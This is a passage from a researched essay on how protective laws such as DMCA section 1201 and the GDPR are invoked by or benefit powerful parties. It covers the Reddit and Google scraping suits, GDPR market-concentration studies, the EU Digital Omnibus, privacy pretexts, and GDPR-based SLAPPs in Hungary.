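A third attempt would carry risks for Google. To satisfy the judge, it has to say that its results contain a lot of other people's copyrighted work. Meredith Rose, a specialist in this law at the campaign group Public Knowledge, told Ars Technica that Google had talked itself "into a little bit of a corner". Publishers could quote such statements in disputes over Google's AI summaries. If the case went ahead, SerpApi could also demand to see the licensing contracts.

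In New York, Reddit still has to prove that the extracts are copyrighted, that their owners authorised the use of SearchGuard to protect them, and that SerpApi and Perplexity got past it. Judge Engelmayer didn't decide whether section 1201 requires a link between circumvention and copyright infringement, because he thought Reddit's allegations met that requirement anyway. He dismissed the claim about tools for bypassing copy controls, since SearchGuard limits who can reach a page but doesn't stop anyone copying it afterwards.

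Perplexity argued that merely buying scraped data breaks no law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). That argument matters to every company that buys data from a scraper. Engelmayer let the claim proceed because Reddit alleged that Perplexity set up and ran the searches itself. His ruling doesn't settle whether a small developer would be liable for buying a finished dataset without running any searches.

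### Damages of $7.06 trillion

Google asked for statutory damages for each act of circumvention. SerpApi's chief executive, Julien Khaleghy, calculated that even at the $200 minimum these would come to $7.06 trillion on Google's own figures. The number of acts behind that sum is

$7,060,000,000,000 ÷ $200 = 35.3 billion.

This is equivalent to 100 million violations a day for 353 days, roughly the time between SearchGuard's launch and Google's suit in December 2025. The calculation counts each automated query as a separate violation and uses the low end of Google's allegation that SerpApi sends hundreds of millions of them a day. At the maximum of $2,500 per violation, the total would be about $88 trillion.

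No court is likely to award anything like this. The Constitution limits grossly excessive awards, and a judge might count violations differently. On the narrowest view, SerpApi has offered one unlawful service and owes at most $2,500. But a defendant can't know in advance how a judge will count the violations.

SerpApi has about 42 staff and annual revenue of a few million dollars. If that revenue is $5 million, the minimum damages for 25,000 acts would equal a full year of it. At 100 million queries a day, SerpApi would reach 25,000 acts in about 22 seconds. Larger awards would make little practical difference because the company couldn't pay them.

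This gives even a defendant with a strong case a reason to settle. Suppose its lawyers put the chance of winning at 95%. The owners still face a one-in-twenty chance of losing the whole company, and they first have to pay for years of litigation, which the court may not order the other side to reimburse. Customers may leave in the meantime in case the service disappears. The owners might reasonably agree to withdraw a lawful product. Google, which had search revenue of $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, faces no comparable danger if it loses.

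Instead of settling, SerpApi hired a large law firm and won two dismissals. Gonzalez Rogers saved it some expense by pausing the exchange of evidence. A three-person start-up might not have managed the same defense. SerpApi also remains exposed to the same damages in New York.

### What the platforms say they are protecting

Reddit's best argument is that a scraper may keep a copy of a post after the user deletes it. People write on Reddit about addiction, trauma and fertility, and some later remove what they wrote. Engelmayer accepted that retaining these posts could damage Reddit's reputation, since users speak more frankly when they trust that deleting a post removes it. Reddit says that its agreements with AI companies contain safeguards for its users, but a company that takes the data without an agreement has not accepted them.

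Reddit also argues that it lost income because Perplexity had no reason to buy a licence while SerpApi could supply the same material, and Engelmayer found this plausible. Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), says in *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping* that SerpApi overrides websites' and rightsholders' choices about who gets their content. Google also says that it has to pay to answer billions of automated queries. Novaknown estimates that SerpApi accounts for 1.5% to 6.5% of Google's search traffic, which would be a real cost even if Google can easily afford it.

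SerpApi is also an imperfect example of a weaker party. Its customers include Nvidia, Uber and Adobe, so cheap scraping partly benefits large companies that could pay for licences. It is suing a smaller rival, SearchApi, in Texas. Mike Masnick of Techdirt opposes Google's suit but still calls SerpApi's behaviour "sketchy".

Critics reply that Google built its own business by copying other people's pages. Google's crawler obeys robots.txt files, but a site that blocks it loses most of its search visitors, so many publishers have little choice. Search Engine Journal notes that Google's theory would let any platform that displays some licensed content block automated access to its public pages. One licensed photograph could then block automated access to a page of links that nobody owns. The July ruling rightly rejected that result, because the photograph's owner has no interest in the links.

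There is also a competition problem, because AI search companies compete with Google's AI answers but can't easily buy its search results in bulk. Google has closed its Custom Search service to new customers, limits existing ones to 10,000 queries a day and plans to shut it down on 1 January 2027. It offers a separate service covering the whole web only to selected partners. SerpApi, which resells Google's results, charges roughly $9 to $25 for 1,000 searches, compared with $5 for Custom Search. It still finds buyers, which suggests that they are paying for volume Google won't sell them. This doesn't prove that Google sued to exclude competitors, because a company with no such plan would also object to a reseller that evades its defences.

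### What the people who wrote the posts gain

Under Reddit's user agreement, which SerpApi quotes in its motion, users keep the copyright in their posts, so they are the people section 1201 was mainly meant to benefit. But they also give Reddit a perpetual, royalty-free licence that expressly covers training AI, so Reddit owes them nothing from its deals. If it shared the reported $60 million equally among 100 million daily users, each would receive 60 cents a year, although a few prolific users might reasonably expect more.

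Reddit users may gain some control over their posts, because Reddit can require licensees to respect deletions and can sue scrapers that don't. But users' licence to Reddit is irrevocable, so this protection depends more on Reddit's policies and contracts than on users' own copyright. A user who is happy for Perplexity to quote a post can do little about Reddit's access controls, because they cover everyone's posts together.

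SerpApi argues that a company with only a non-exclusive licence cannot keep others away from its users' posts. That is true in an ordinary infringement suit. Section 1201 is so valuable to Reddit because it gives a platform much of the power to exclude others, even though its users never transferred that power to it.

Reddit's lawsuit is a weak example of a law being used against the people it was meant to protect, because Reddit is suing scrapers and an AI company rather than the users who wrote the posts. If Reddit lost, AI companies could take the posts without paying anyone, and those users would still earn nothing from them. The better criticism is that Reddit is using a law made for authors and keeping the proceeds.

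### Video creators' own suits

Some YouTube creators are also using section 1201, in class actions against Snap and Meta over video scraping, according to the software maker's blog Actually Useful Extensions. Whitford (2026), in *Reddit's US claims against Perplexity AI, scraper survive under DMCA reading*, notes that Engelmayer's broad interpretation could help plaintiffs in disputes over AI training.

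Creators who own their videos can easily show that the law was meant to protect them. But because YouTube runs the locks, they also have to show that it does so with their permission. That would be fairly easy under Engelmayer's approach, while Gonzalez Rogers's would require more detail about what creators agreed to when they uploaded their work.

The creators also have to show that the lock controls access. Anyone can watch most YouTube videos for free, so an AI company can argue that YouTube's measures are only copy controls, which section 1201 doesn't forbid bypassing. The creators can answer with Engelmayer's reasoning that a lock can let people in and still control access by machines.

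If creators succeed, the damages rule that threatens SerpApi would help them. A creator with 300 scraped videos could claim at least $60,000 if the court counted one act per video, without proving what each video was worth to the company that scraped it.

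## Did European data protection law strengthen the largest technology firms?

PepsiCo, Lexmark and Reddit used protective laws by going to court. Critics of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) say it benefited large technology firms without any lawsuits, because they can comply more easily than their competitors. There is some good evidence for this. In the week after the law took effect, websites dropped many of their outside suppliers, and Google and Facebook lost less business than most. But most of the measured effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, and even if large firms gained, the people the law protects were not necessarily worse off.

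### What the GDPR requires

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and gave firms until 25 May 2018 to comply. It protects data subjects, the people whom personal data describe, and covers anyone in the EU, whatever their citizenship. It also binds foreign firms that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour, as Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2020) explain in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*.

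Personal data includes a computer's internet address and the identifiers in cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser. A firm needs one of six legal grounds to use such data, and regulators consider consent the right one for most online tracking. Firms must also use only the data they need, a principle called data minimisation. People can ask a firm to show them their data, correct it, erase it or transfer it elsewhere, and they can object to its use.

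Before the GDPR, the maximum fine was typically between €12,000 and €600,000, depending on the country. It is now €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €20 million maximum applies to every firm with turnover below €500 million, so a firm with turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined two years' turnover, while a firm with turnover of €100 billion could be fined at most 4% of one year's. But regulators can fine far less than the maximum, as France did when it fined the newspaper site lefigaro.fr €50,000 in 2021.

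### Three ways the law could favour large firms

Much of the cost of complying with the law is fixed. Firms have to audit how they use data, secure that data and report breaches. Peukert and colleagues cite industry estimates of $7.8 billion for the 500 largest American companies and $1.1 billion for 350 large British ones, an average of about $15.6 million and $3.1 million per company. A small firm couldn't afford those sums, but it also has less data to audit. The estimates cover only large companies, so they can't show whether small ones paid more in proportion to their size.

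The law may also lead websites to choose well-known suppliers. A typical site relies on outside companies to sell its advertising space, count its visitors and play its videos, and these companies usually receive data about each visitor. The site can share legal responsibility for what happens to that data. In July 2019, for example, the European Court of Justice held that a website with Facebook's "Like" button was jointly responsible with Facebook for some of the data the button collected. A site owner who can't inspect every supplier may keep the well-known ones and drop the rest.

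Large firms may also get consent more easily. Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker modelled this in *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (2015). Suppose a person would pay 5 cents to avoid answering a consent request. A large portal with email, news and video is worth 50 cents to her and asks only once, so she agrees. A small site with excellent reviews of hiking boots is worth 4 cents to her, so she closes the page, though she would have used the site without the request. Because its reviews are free, the site can't win her back by cutting the price.

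A supplier that the public never deals with is in an even weaker position. A little-known advertising company has to rely on websites to ask people for consent on its behalf, while Google can ask its account holders directly.

### How a market can become more concentrated without anyone growing

Most of the research uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which Kandpal and colleagues applied to Indian farmers' crops. Here the market shares are in per cent, so a monopoly scores 10,000 instead of 1. At the time of these studies, American competition authorities called a market highly concentrated if it scored above 2,500, and looked more closely at mergers that added at least 100 points.

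Suppose five suppliers have shares of 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 per cent:

40² + 20² + 20² + 10² + 10² = 2,600

One of the small suppliers closes, and the other four take over its customers in proportion to their size. Their shares become 44.4, 22.2, 22.2 and 11.1 per cent:

44.4² + 22.2² + 22.2² + 11.1² ≈ 3,086

The index has risen by 19%, but it would rise by the same amount if the customers didn't replace the lost supplier. Suppose websites have 100 contracts with suppliers, 40 of them with the largest. If ten contracts with a small supplier end and aren't replaced, the largest supplier's share rises from 40% to 44.4% (40 of 90) without it winning any customers. This matters for the GDPR because lawmakers wanted websites to share data with fewer companies.

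### What websites did in 2018

The main study, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), followed more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018. It used software that loaded each page as if from France and recorded which outside suppliers the page contacted. A supplier's market share was its share of all links between websites and suppliers. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers, and concentration among suppliers was 17% higher.

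The working-paper version, *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), gives more detail.

| | Just before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suppliers per website | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Advertising suppliers per website | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| HHI, all suppliers | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| HHI, advertising suppliers | 348 | 436 | 367 |

About three quarters of the fall in the number of suppliers websites used came within days of the deadline, so the GDPR very likely caused it. By the end of the year, the overall fall in suppliers and the overall rise in concentration had both faded. The main exception was advertising, where websites still used 6% fewer suppliers and concentration was still 6.3% higher than before among the sites scanned both times.

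Google and Facebook account for all of the initial rise in concentration. In an earlier version of the study, Johnson and Shriver (2020) excluded the two companies from the analysis and found that concentration among the remaining suppliers fell by 6.2%. Google's share of all links rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, and Facebook's from 3.4% to 3.6%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

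Yet fewer websites used either company's services. The proportion of sites using Google Analytics, which measures visits, fell from 78.3% to 72.0%, and the proportion using Facebook fell from 49.8% to 45.0%. As in the example of the 100 contracts, the companies' share grew while the total shrank.

These results fit the second explanation, websites' choice of suppliers, better than the other two. If compliance costs had driven suppliers out of Europe, some sizeable ones would have disappeared from the data, but none did. Of the suppliers that had served more than 100 sites, 93% lost some of them. Johnson and Shriver suggest that websites may have thought the largest suppliers had better products or were better at complying. Google's decision not to join the advertising industry's common system for passing on users' consent choices may also have contributed, because it put pressure on publishers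 to choose between Google and its competitors.

The evidence on consent is less clear. Concentration rose by 17.8% among sites that used a specialised consent tool and by 16.8% among the others, so Johnson and Shriver concluded that consent had little influence. But most sites contacted their suppliers before visitors had responded to a consent request, which regulators consider unlawful. Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker's model concerns how people behave when refusing consent has an effect, which was often not the case in 2018.

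The study also had only one scan from before the deadline and no good comparison group, because websites outside Europe had to obey the GDPR too if they served Europeans. The law's effect may therefore have faded less than it appears. The number of suppliers per site had been growing by about 6% a year, and if that growth had continued without the GDPR, the average at the end of 2018 would have been about 15 instead of 14.6. An HHI of 146 is also extremely low, and it combines advertising brokers, video hosts and fraud detectors into one market, although they don't compete with each other. Among suppliers of visitor statistics alone, where Google Analytics dominates, the index was already above 4,100 and rose by another 239 points before returning to its old level.

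Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. Starting a year before the GDPR applied let them account for existing trends. They found that Google gained market share, while every other supplier lost share or stayed level. Their data recorded what an American visitor would see, so they captured a website's response to the GDPR only if the site changed its pages for everyone. Many did, including sites aimed mainly at people outside the EU.

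Some of the privacy gain lasted for at least the six months that the data cover, even though websites soon returned to adding outside suppliers. Their use of cookies set by those suppliers stayed lower, and the websites used more of their own cookies instead.

### Apps and start-ups

Counting the suppliers on existing websites reveals little about firms that never start. Two other studies looked at market entry and investment, where fixed compliance costs should matter most.

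Janssen and co-authors (2022) studied the apps in Google's app store and found that many left after the GDPR and fewer new ones appeared. The fall in new apps is more worrying because some of the missing apps might have become popular, and nobody can say which, whereas an app that left may already have been abandoned by its developer and had few users. Even so, the law was meant to discourage developers who would have made money only by selling users' locations.

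Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that venture capital investment in EU technology firms fell relative to investment in US ones after the GDPR. Their title specifies "short-run effects", and investors may have delayed some deals rather than cancelled them while they waited to see how regulators would apply an unfamiliar law. Lower investment also shows only that new firms found it harder to raise money, not that Google or Facebook gained customers as a result.

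### What happened after 2018

Both website studies end in 2018, and later research covers privacy more than competition. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of web tracking, reports that sites embedded fewer trackers after the GDPR but that the structure of the tracking industry changed little. It adds that the law "may have inadvertently increased market concentration", but it bases this on earlier studies, not new measurements. It is therefore unclear whether Google's gain lasted.

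Weak enforcement makes the early results harder to interpret. EU regulators issued few fines in 2018. They issued none over websites' use of these suppliers until the end of 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies. In a 2020 survey, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked staff, money or technical resources. Websites also had a strong reason to bring suppliers back, because advertising space sells for about half as much without cookie identifiers.

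Websites may have cut suppliers in May 2018 because they expected large fines, then restored them when no fines came. Johnson and Shriver therefore argue that the first week is a better guide to the effects of strict enforcement than the end of the year. Their argument is supported by the fact that sites with only a few European visitors cut more suppliers than sites with many, perhaps because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue. A company that earned 2% of its revenue in the EU could face a fine worth at least two years of its EU revenue.

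Strict enforcement wouldn't necessarily drive websites to Google as fear of enforcement did. Google looked like the safe choice partly because no regulator had yet punished it over cookies. If authorities had started with the largest suppliers, websites might have left them first. The law allows authorities to do this, but in cross-border cases the regulator of the country where a firm has its main European base takes the lead, so one understaffed office can delay action against a company that operates across the EU.

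Compliance with the GDPR was still patchy years after it took effect. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) used archived web pages to reconstruct cookie banners in 30 countries from 2018 to 2024. It tested whether the companies that supply consent tools had gradually settled on designs that obey the law, and found the opposite. The measured effects of the GDPR are therefore those of a law that many websites only partly followed.

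### Were data subjects worse off?

The GDPR was written to protect data subjects, not small advertising companies. If websites drop these companies, the law has harmed the people it was meant to protect only if those people end up with less privacy or worse services.

In June 2018 data subjects seem to have had slightly more privacy than before the GDPR. The average page contacted two fewer companies, as lawmakers had intended, and even Google received data from fewer sites. However, concentration rose by 23.8% among suppliers likely to handle personal data, compared with 5.0% among the others. This could matter for privacy because a full browsing history reveals more than a fragment, so a person might reasonably prefer twelve companies with a fragment of her history each to one company with nearly all of it. But Google already had the most complete record before the GDPR, and on this evidence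 its record became slightly less complete.

Data subjects could still lose indirectly. If competitors disappeared, Google might charge publishers more to sell their advertising space, and publishers might respond with fewer articles or more adverts. The study by Johnson and colleagues had no data on prices, so this remains untested. If fewer new apps were released, people who would have used the missing ones would lose out more directly.

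Johnson doesn't regard the findings as a case against privacy law. In AdExchanger's *Privacy regs like GDPR hurt competition in the short term, study finds*, he said lawmakers should consider the side effects of privacy rules and how to reduce them. None of these studies examines who lobbied for the GDPR, so they can't support a claim of capture. They support only the narrower claim that a law that made websites nervous about their suppliers briefly favoured the two best-known suppliers, and favoured Google's advertising business for somewhat longer.

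### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several digital laws, including the GDPR, the separate EU rules on cookies, and the AI Act. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) says the Commission is promoting the package as a way to save €5 billion by 2029.

The changes to the GDPR are not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, must both agree to them. The Council announced its position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October 2026. Talks in Parliament had stalled by early December after a split within the European People's Party, the largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv. Parliament needs a position before it can negotiate with the Council.

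The most disputed proposal concerns what counts as personal data. Under the Commission's version, data wouldn't necessarily be personal just because somebody could use it to identify an individual. An advertising broker that buys browsing histories labelled with random codes could argue that the data is not personal in its hands, even though the website that issued the codes can match them to names. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the EU's data protection supervisor, objected that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", reports White (2026), in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The governments agreed with him and kept the current definition. Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers drafting Parliament's position, also opposes changing it, according to Tar (2026), in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*.

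| Subject | Commission's proposal | Council's position | Who would probably gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Narrow it | Keep it, and add standards for data with names replaced by codes | Under the Commission's version, companies that trade in coded data |
| Training AI on personal data | Make it easier | Clarify the legal ground, and allow some use of sensitive data with safeguards | Mainly firms that already hold a lot of data |
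| Cookies | Require fewer consent requests | No consent needed for providing a service, measuring audiences or securing a device | Small websites, and possibly Google Analytics |
| Reporting data breaches and cyber incidents | One entry point for the whole EU | One entry point in each country | Under the Commission's version, firms that operate in several countries |

The effects in the last column are inferred from how each rule would work, since nobody can measure them yet. A narrower definition of personal data might help small brokers more than Google, because Google knows the names of many of its users and would still have to treat their data as personal. That could increase competition in advertising, but the added competitors would be companies that track people with fewer restrictions.

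Making it legally easier to train AI on personal data would favour large firms more clearly. A social network with 100 million members can train a model on their posts, while a start-up with no members has to buy or scrape its data. The start-up would gain too, since scraped pages are full of personal data and it can't afford a long dispute over using them, but the same permission is worth more to the firm with more data. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"; Rudl, 2026), published by the German news site netzpolitik.org, criticises the governments' version on privacy grounds, as its title suggests.

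The effect of the cookie exemption depends on who may collect the statistics it covers. If it covers visitor statistics that a website collects for itself, it would save a small publisher the cost of a consent tool. If it also covers statistics that an outside supplier collects, many sites could use Google Analytics without asking visitors for consent.

Business groups and privacy groups both dislike the result so far. In June 2026 Svenskt Näringsliv complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the governments were retreating from simplification, and in December it and its Nordic counterparts proposed seven amendments. In *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), a coalition that includes the French human rights league LDH urges lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights in the name of simplification. *A Real Digital Omnibus for European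 Competitiveness and Security*, by the technologist Robin Berjon, argues that a few of the Commission's provisions would really simplify the rules, but that more of them would work against the Commission's own aims.

Some critics suspect that large technology firms are behind the changes. Transparency International EU and other watchdogs objected when Parliament's industry committee chose Aura Salla to lead its work on the package, because Salla had lobbied for Meta (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*). The campaign group noyb reviewed more than 1,000 amendments for its *Ranking* of which members of Parliament would reduce people's privacy. Neither a past job nor a vote for looser rules proves capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, and the governments have so far not backed the best-known clause.

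The package could also affect data subjects because the Commission proposes to adjust their right to see their own data. Uber drivers have used this right to defend their rights as workers. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that the European Trade Union Institute concluded in a study that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights, and notes that the Commission put it forward without a full assessment of its effects.

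## When is privacy law used to shield powerful companies and people?

Google gained from the GDPR in 2018 without invoking it against anybody, but other companies and people invoke privacy on purpose. A company may refuse to share user data with outsiders, saying that it must protect its users' privacy, though those users may not want this protection. Somebody in the news may also use data protection law against a journalist, citing their own privacy.

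### Keeping data from outsiders

In *Privacy Pretexts* (2022), the law professor Rory Van Loo argues that companies increasingly cite privacy to avoid competition and accountability. Amazon, Meta and Google cite it to keep information from competitors, and banks under investigation withhold files from the US consumer finance regulator on the grounds that the files contain customers' details. Van Loo accepts that such claims contain some truth. But they also shut out people's "data allies": the competitors, regulators and digital helpers that need personal data to act in those people's interests. For example, an app that looks for a cheaper loan needs access to its user's bank records.

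The difficulty is that anyone who wants the data will claim to be an ally, including advertisers.

Apple's App Tracking Transparency illustrates the problem because it does protect people. Since April 2021, iPhone and iPad apps have had to show a prompt from Apple and get permission before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. Without permission, an advertiser can't easily link the advert someone saw in a game to the shoes they later bought elsewhere.

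On 31 March 2025 France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million for how it ran this system until July 2023. The authority didn't object to the system's aim, but its *Targeted advertising* describes the implementation as neither necessary nor proportionate. Apple's prompt didn't satisfy European consent rules, so publishers had to show a second request. Users had to consent twice to allow tracking, but only had to refuse once to block it. Apple didn't ask users of its own apps for consent to personalised adverts until it released iOS 15 in late 2021, and then asked only once. The authority found that smaller publishers suffered most, because they depend on other companies' data, while the big platforms have their own.

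Italy's competition authority fined Apple a further €98.6 million in December 2025. It also objected to the double request, and thought a single request would have protected users just as well. Apple has appealed the French fine. In April 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal refused to exclude the trade associations behind the complaint, but it had not yet ruled on the fine, according to the case tracker *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

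Those associations represent online advertisers and publishers. Their press release, *The Alliance Digitale, the Geste, the SRI, et the Udecam welcome* (2025), overstates the decision by treating it as a finding that Apple's system is illegal. The authority ordered no particular change and left Apple free to keep the prompt. Bamberger and Corren (2026) argue that most competition arguments don't align with privacy, and that promoting competition sometimes directly reduces privacy. If Apple dropped the prompt, small publishers would earn more and users would have less control over tracking.

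It is also unproven that Apple designed the system to help itself. LexBlog's *French Competition Authority fines Apple €150 million for abusive implementation* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that the change brought Apple's own advertising business a windfall, but Apple could have gained without planning to.

### Facebook and the political adverts

Facebook's privacy argument against researchers at New York University (NYU) was weaker. Their Ad Observatory project asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political adverts they saw on Facebook and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. On 3 August 2021 Facebook closed the researchers' accounts, which cut off their access to its advertising archive. It said they had scraped data without permission and that it was acting in line with its privacy programme under a 2019 order from the US Federal Trade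 Commission (FTC).

Facebook had some reason to be careful, because volunteers can't consent on behalf of their friends. The FTC made that order after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an app installed by about 270,000 people collected data on as many as 87 million.

But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the NYU extension's code and found that it didn't collect personal posts or information about friends. The extension did collect details about some parties who hadn't installed it, but these were advertisers, whose names Facebook already displayed on the adverts.

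Facebook soon conceded that the order had not required it to close the accounts, and cited its own rules instead. Two days after the closure, Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg and acknowledged the correction. He said the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that he hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext. The letter was not a ruling and did not oblige Facebook to let the researchers back in.

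### Drivers who wanted their own records

Drivers for Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that also operated in Britain, had a firmer legal basis than the NYU researchers because they were asking for data about themselves. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of their personal data, but providing it must not harm the rights of others. The companies supplied some records and withheld more, citing passengers' privacy and trade secrets, among other reasons. The drivers sued in Amsterdam.

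In March 2021 the district court gave the drivers only part of what they wanted. It rejected the argument that they were abusing their rights by seeking evidence for employment disputes. It ordered the companies to release passengers' ratings of drivers in anonymised form. The companies' point about passengers' privacy therefore justified removing names, but not withholding the ratings.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal went much further in April 2023 and ordered the companies to explain automated decisions that affected drivers' work and pay. Uber did not fully comply with one of the rulings, and that October a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. In January 2024 the Dutch data protection authority announced a €10 million fine against Uber, partly because the company had made it needlessly hard for drivers to request their data.

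### The energy drink makers and the rich list

The Barabás family, which owns Hell Energy, became one of Hungary's most influential business families in little more than a decade, with help from state subsidies. In September 2019 Forbes Hungary put the company on its list of the largest family firms. Forbes had estimated the firm's value from public records, sent its calculations to the company and asked for comments, according to a decision by Hungary's data protection authority (NAIH, 2020). The family objected to any use of their data.

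On 19 December 2019, a Budapest court barred Forbes from publishing the claimants' personal data until it had decided the case, according to *GDPR weaponized* by the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (HCLU), which represented Forbes. Forbes had to recall from newsstands its January issue, which listed the 50 richest Hungarians.

*Court orders recall of Forbes Hungary following GDPR complaint*, from the press freedom group International Press Institute, reports almost correctly that the suit did not challenge the truth of the information. In their complaint to NAIH, Hungary's data protection authority, the owners did call the word "family" misleading, because only some relatives owned the company, and they disputed Forbes's inferences about their personal wealth. But they presented these as data errors, and Forbes pointed out that they hadn't used the ordinary procedures for correcting the press.

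The next case involved the political weekly Magyar Narancs. *Hungarian court gags investigative report, citing EU data protection law* (2020), from the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), reports that the journalist Ákos Keller-Alánt sent Hell Energy eleven questions. The company didn't answer, but a court granted an injunction on 29 September 2020, and the paper had to print the article with part of it missing. Hell Energy told CPJ that an independent court had applied the law and that everyone must accept its judgments.

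### Why a true article could break the law

A defamation claim normally fails if the article is true. *Must cases be unfounded to qualify as SLAPPs?* (2025), by Perczel, a lawyer at HCLU, explains why a GDPR claim can still succeed. The Hungarian authority interpreted the law as applying to a journalist roughly as follows.

1. Writing a businessman's name in a file already counts as processing personal data. The publisher becomes a data controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use the data, even if it never prints a word.
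2. A controller needs a legal ground. Forbes said that it was performing a task in the public interest. The authority accepted only "legitimate interest", which requires the publisher to weigh its reasons against each person's privacy and document the result.
3. The publisher must tell the person about the data and this weighing before publication, and the person can object. Someone under investigation may use the warning to destroy evidence or seek an injunction.
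4. A publisher that skips these steps has broken the law even if every word is accurate.

If each assessment took three hours, a list of 50 people would need 150 hours, or nearly four weeks of one employee's time.

Perczel argues that accepting the public interest ground would have removed the duty to notify people. That seems too strong, because Article 14 of the GDPR requires controllers to inform people whichever ground they use. It makes an exception where notice would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. This exception would fit an investigation well, but the authority refused to apply it to Forbes, according to *Hungary*, an interview with HCLU's lawyers by Media Defence, a charity that helps fund their work.

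Article 85 of the GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression and to exempt journalism from many of the regulation's duties where necessary. Hungary passed no such exemption, so HCLU's lawyers blame Hungary's implementation more than the regulation itself.

The injunctions did the most damage. Hungarian courts compare the harm to each side when they decide whether to grant one. In August 2020 the Curia, Hungary's supreme court, held that courts couldn't weigh press freedom against data protection at that stage, because this would prejudge the main case. The harm to Forbes that courts could still consider was limited to costs such as reprinting the magazine, and the ban lasted more than four years.

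### What the courts eventually decided

In July 2020, the authority had fined Forbes 2 million forints (about €5,700) for failing to weigh the interests properly and inform the family, but refused to order Forbes to erase the data. NAIH (2020) reached a similar result on another wealthy family's complaint, with a fine of 2.5 million forints. HCLU says the authority regarded the rich lists as gossip rather than the work of a public watchdog.

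The courts upheld the fine in the Hell case, but the owners lost their main civil claim. Hungary's Constitutional Court summarised the civil case when it refused to hear their complaint on 31 March 2026 (Alkotmánybíróság, 2026). The Curia had found that Forbes could publish the owners' name because of their economic role, their wealth and their company's use of public money. The information came from public registers and concerned business, not family life. Forbes had broken its duties to inform the owners and to answer a request for access, but that didn't make publication unlawful.

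HCLU's *Data-protection-based (GDPR) SLAPP cases in Hungary* shows that the January 2024 Forbes victory some accounts mention came in a separate case, brought by László Bige, another of the richest Hungarians.

The Budapest Court of Appeal has since gone further in a Magyar Narancs case. Media Defence reports that the court rejected readings of the GDPR that conflict with the democratic role of the press. That should free journalists from giving notice that would ruin an investigation. But the question isn't settled, because the Curia, which is the higher court, had upheld the duty to notify in the Forbes case. The government elected in April 2026 has promised new press legislation. The European Court of Human Rights asked Hungary in February 2026 to respond to Forbes's complaint about the injunction, but has not yet ruled.

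The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (HCLU) counts more than 30 proceedings in ten cases between Forbes and the owners of Hell since 2019. It calls them a SLAPP, a strategic lawsuit against public participation, meant to silence critics through cost and delay. Two of the owners sued HCLU over that label, demanded 10 million forints and lost at every level of court. But the courts did find that Forbes had broken some of its duties, so the owners' claims against it weren't baseless. This matters because the EU's directive against SLAPPs covers only unfounded claims.

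### How common is this?

About a third of the 34 Hungarian news outlets that HCLU contacted in 2023 had faced such a case. Across Europe, a 2025 report recorded 15 SLAPPs based on the GDPR, according to Civil Liberties Union for Europe's *Third-Party Intervention* (2026), a submission to the human rights court by several campaign groups.

Britain's figures look far larger. Bullough, in *Why oligarchs love European data-protection laws*, writes that claimants brought nearly 300 data protection cases against the media there in 2021, double the previous year's number. This total doesn't separate oligarchs from ordinary people with good claims, so it doesn't show how many cases were abusive. Bullough concedes that such claims are hard to win and the awards are smaller than in defamation cases.

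Even an unsuccessful claim can do harm. Charlotte Leslie, a former member of Parliament, wrote internal reports for the Conservative Party about one of its donors, the businessman Mohamed Amersi. He then demanded the data she held on him. Bullough says that resisting cost her thousands of pounds, and that before Amersi withdrew the complaint she had handed over enough to risk exposing some sources. British law exempts journalism, but a newsroom may still have to do expensive work on a request before it can rely on the exemption.

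### Who counts as a journalist?

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe describes how four countries apply Article 85.

| Country | Rule for journalism | What a person in a story can do |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Largely exempt from the GDPR, apart from duties such as keeping data secure | Sue after publication under general privacy and reputation law |
| Poland | Exempt from listed articles, including those on notice, access and objection | Rely on the articles that still apply and on other laws |
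| Austria | The Constitutional Court struck down a blanket exemption | Have their privacy weighed against the media's interests |
| Hungary | No specific exemption | Bring a GDPR claim, which the courts weigh case by case |

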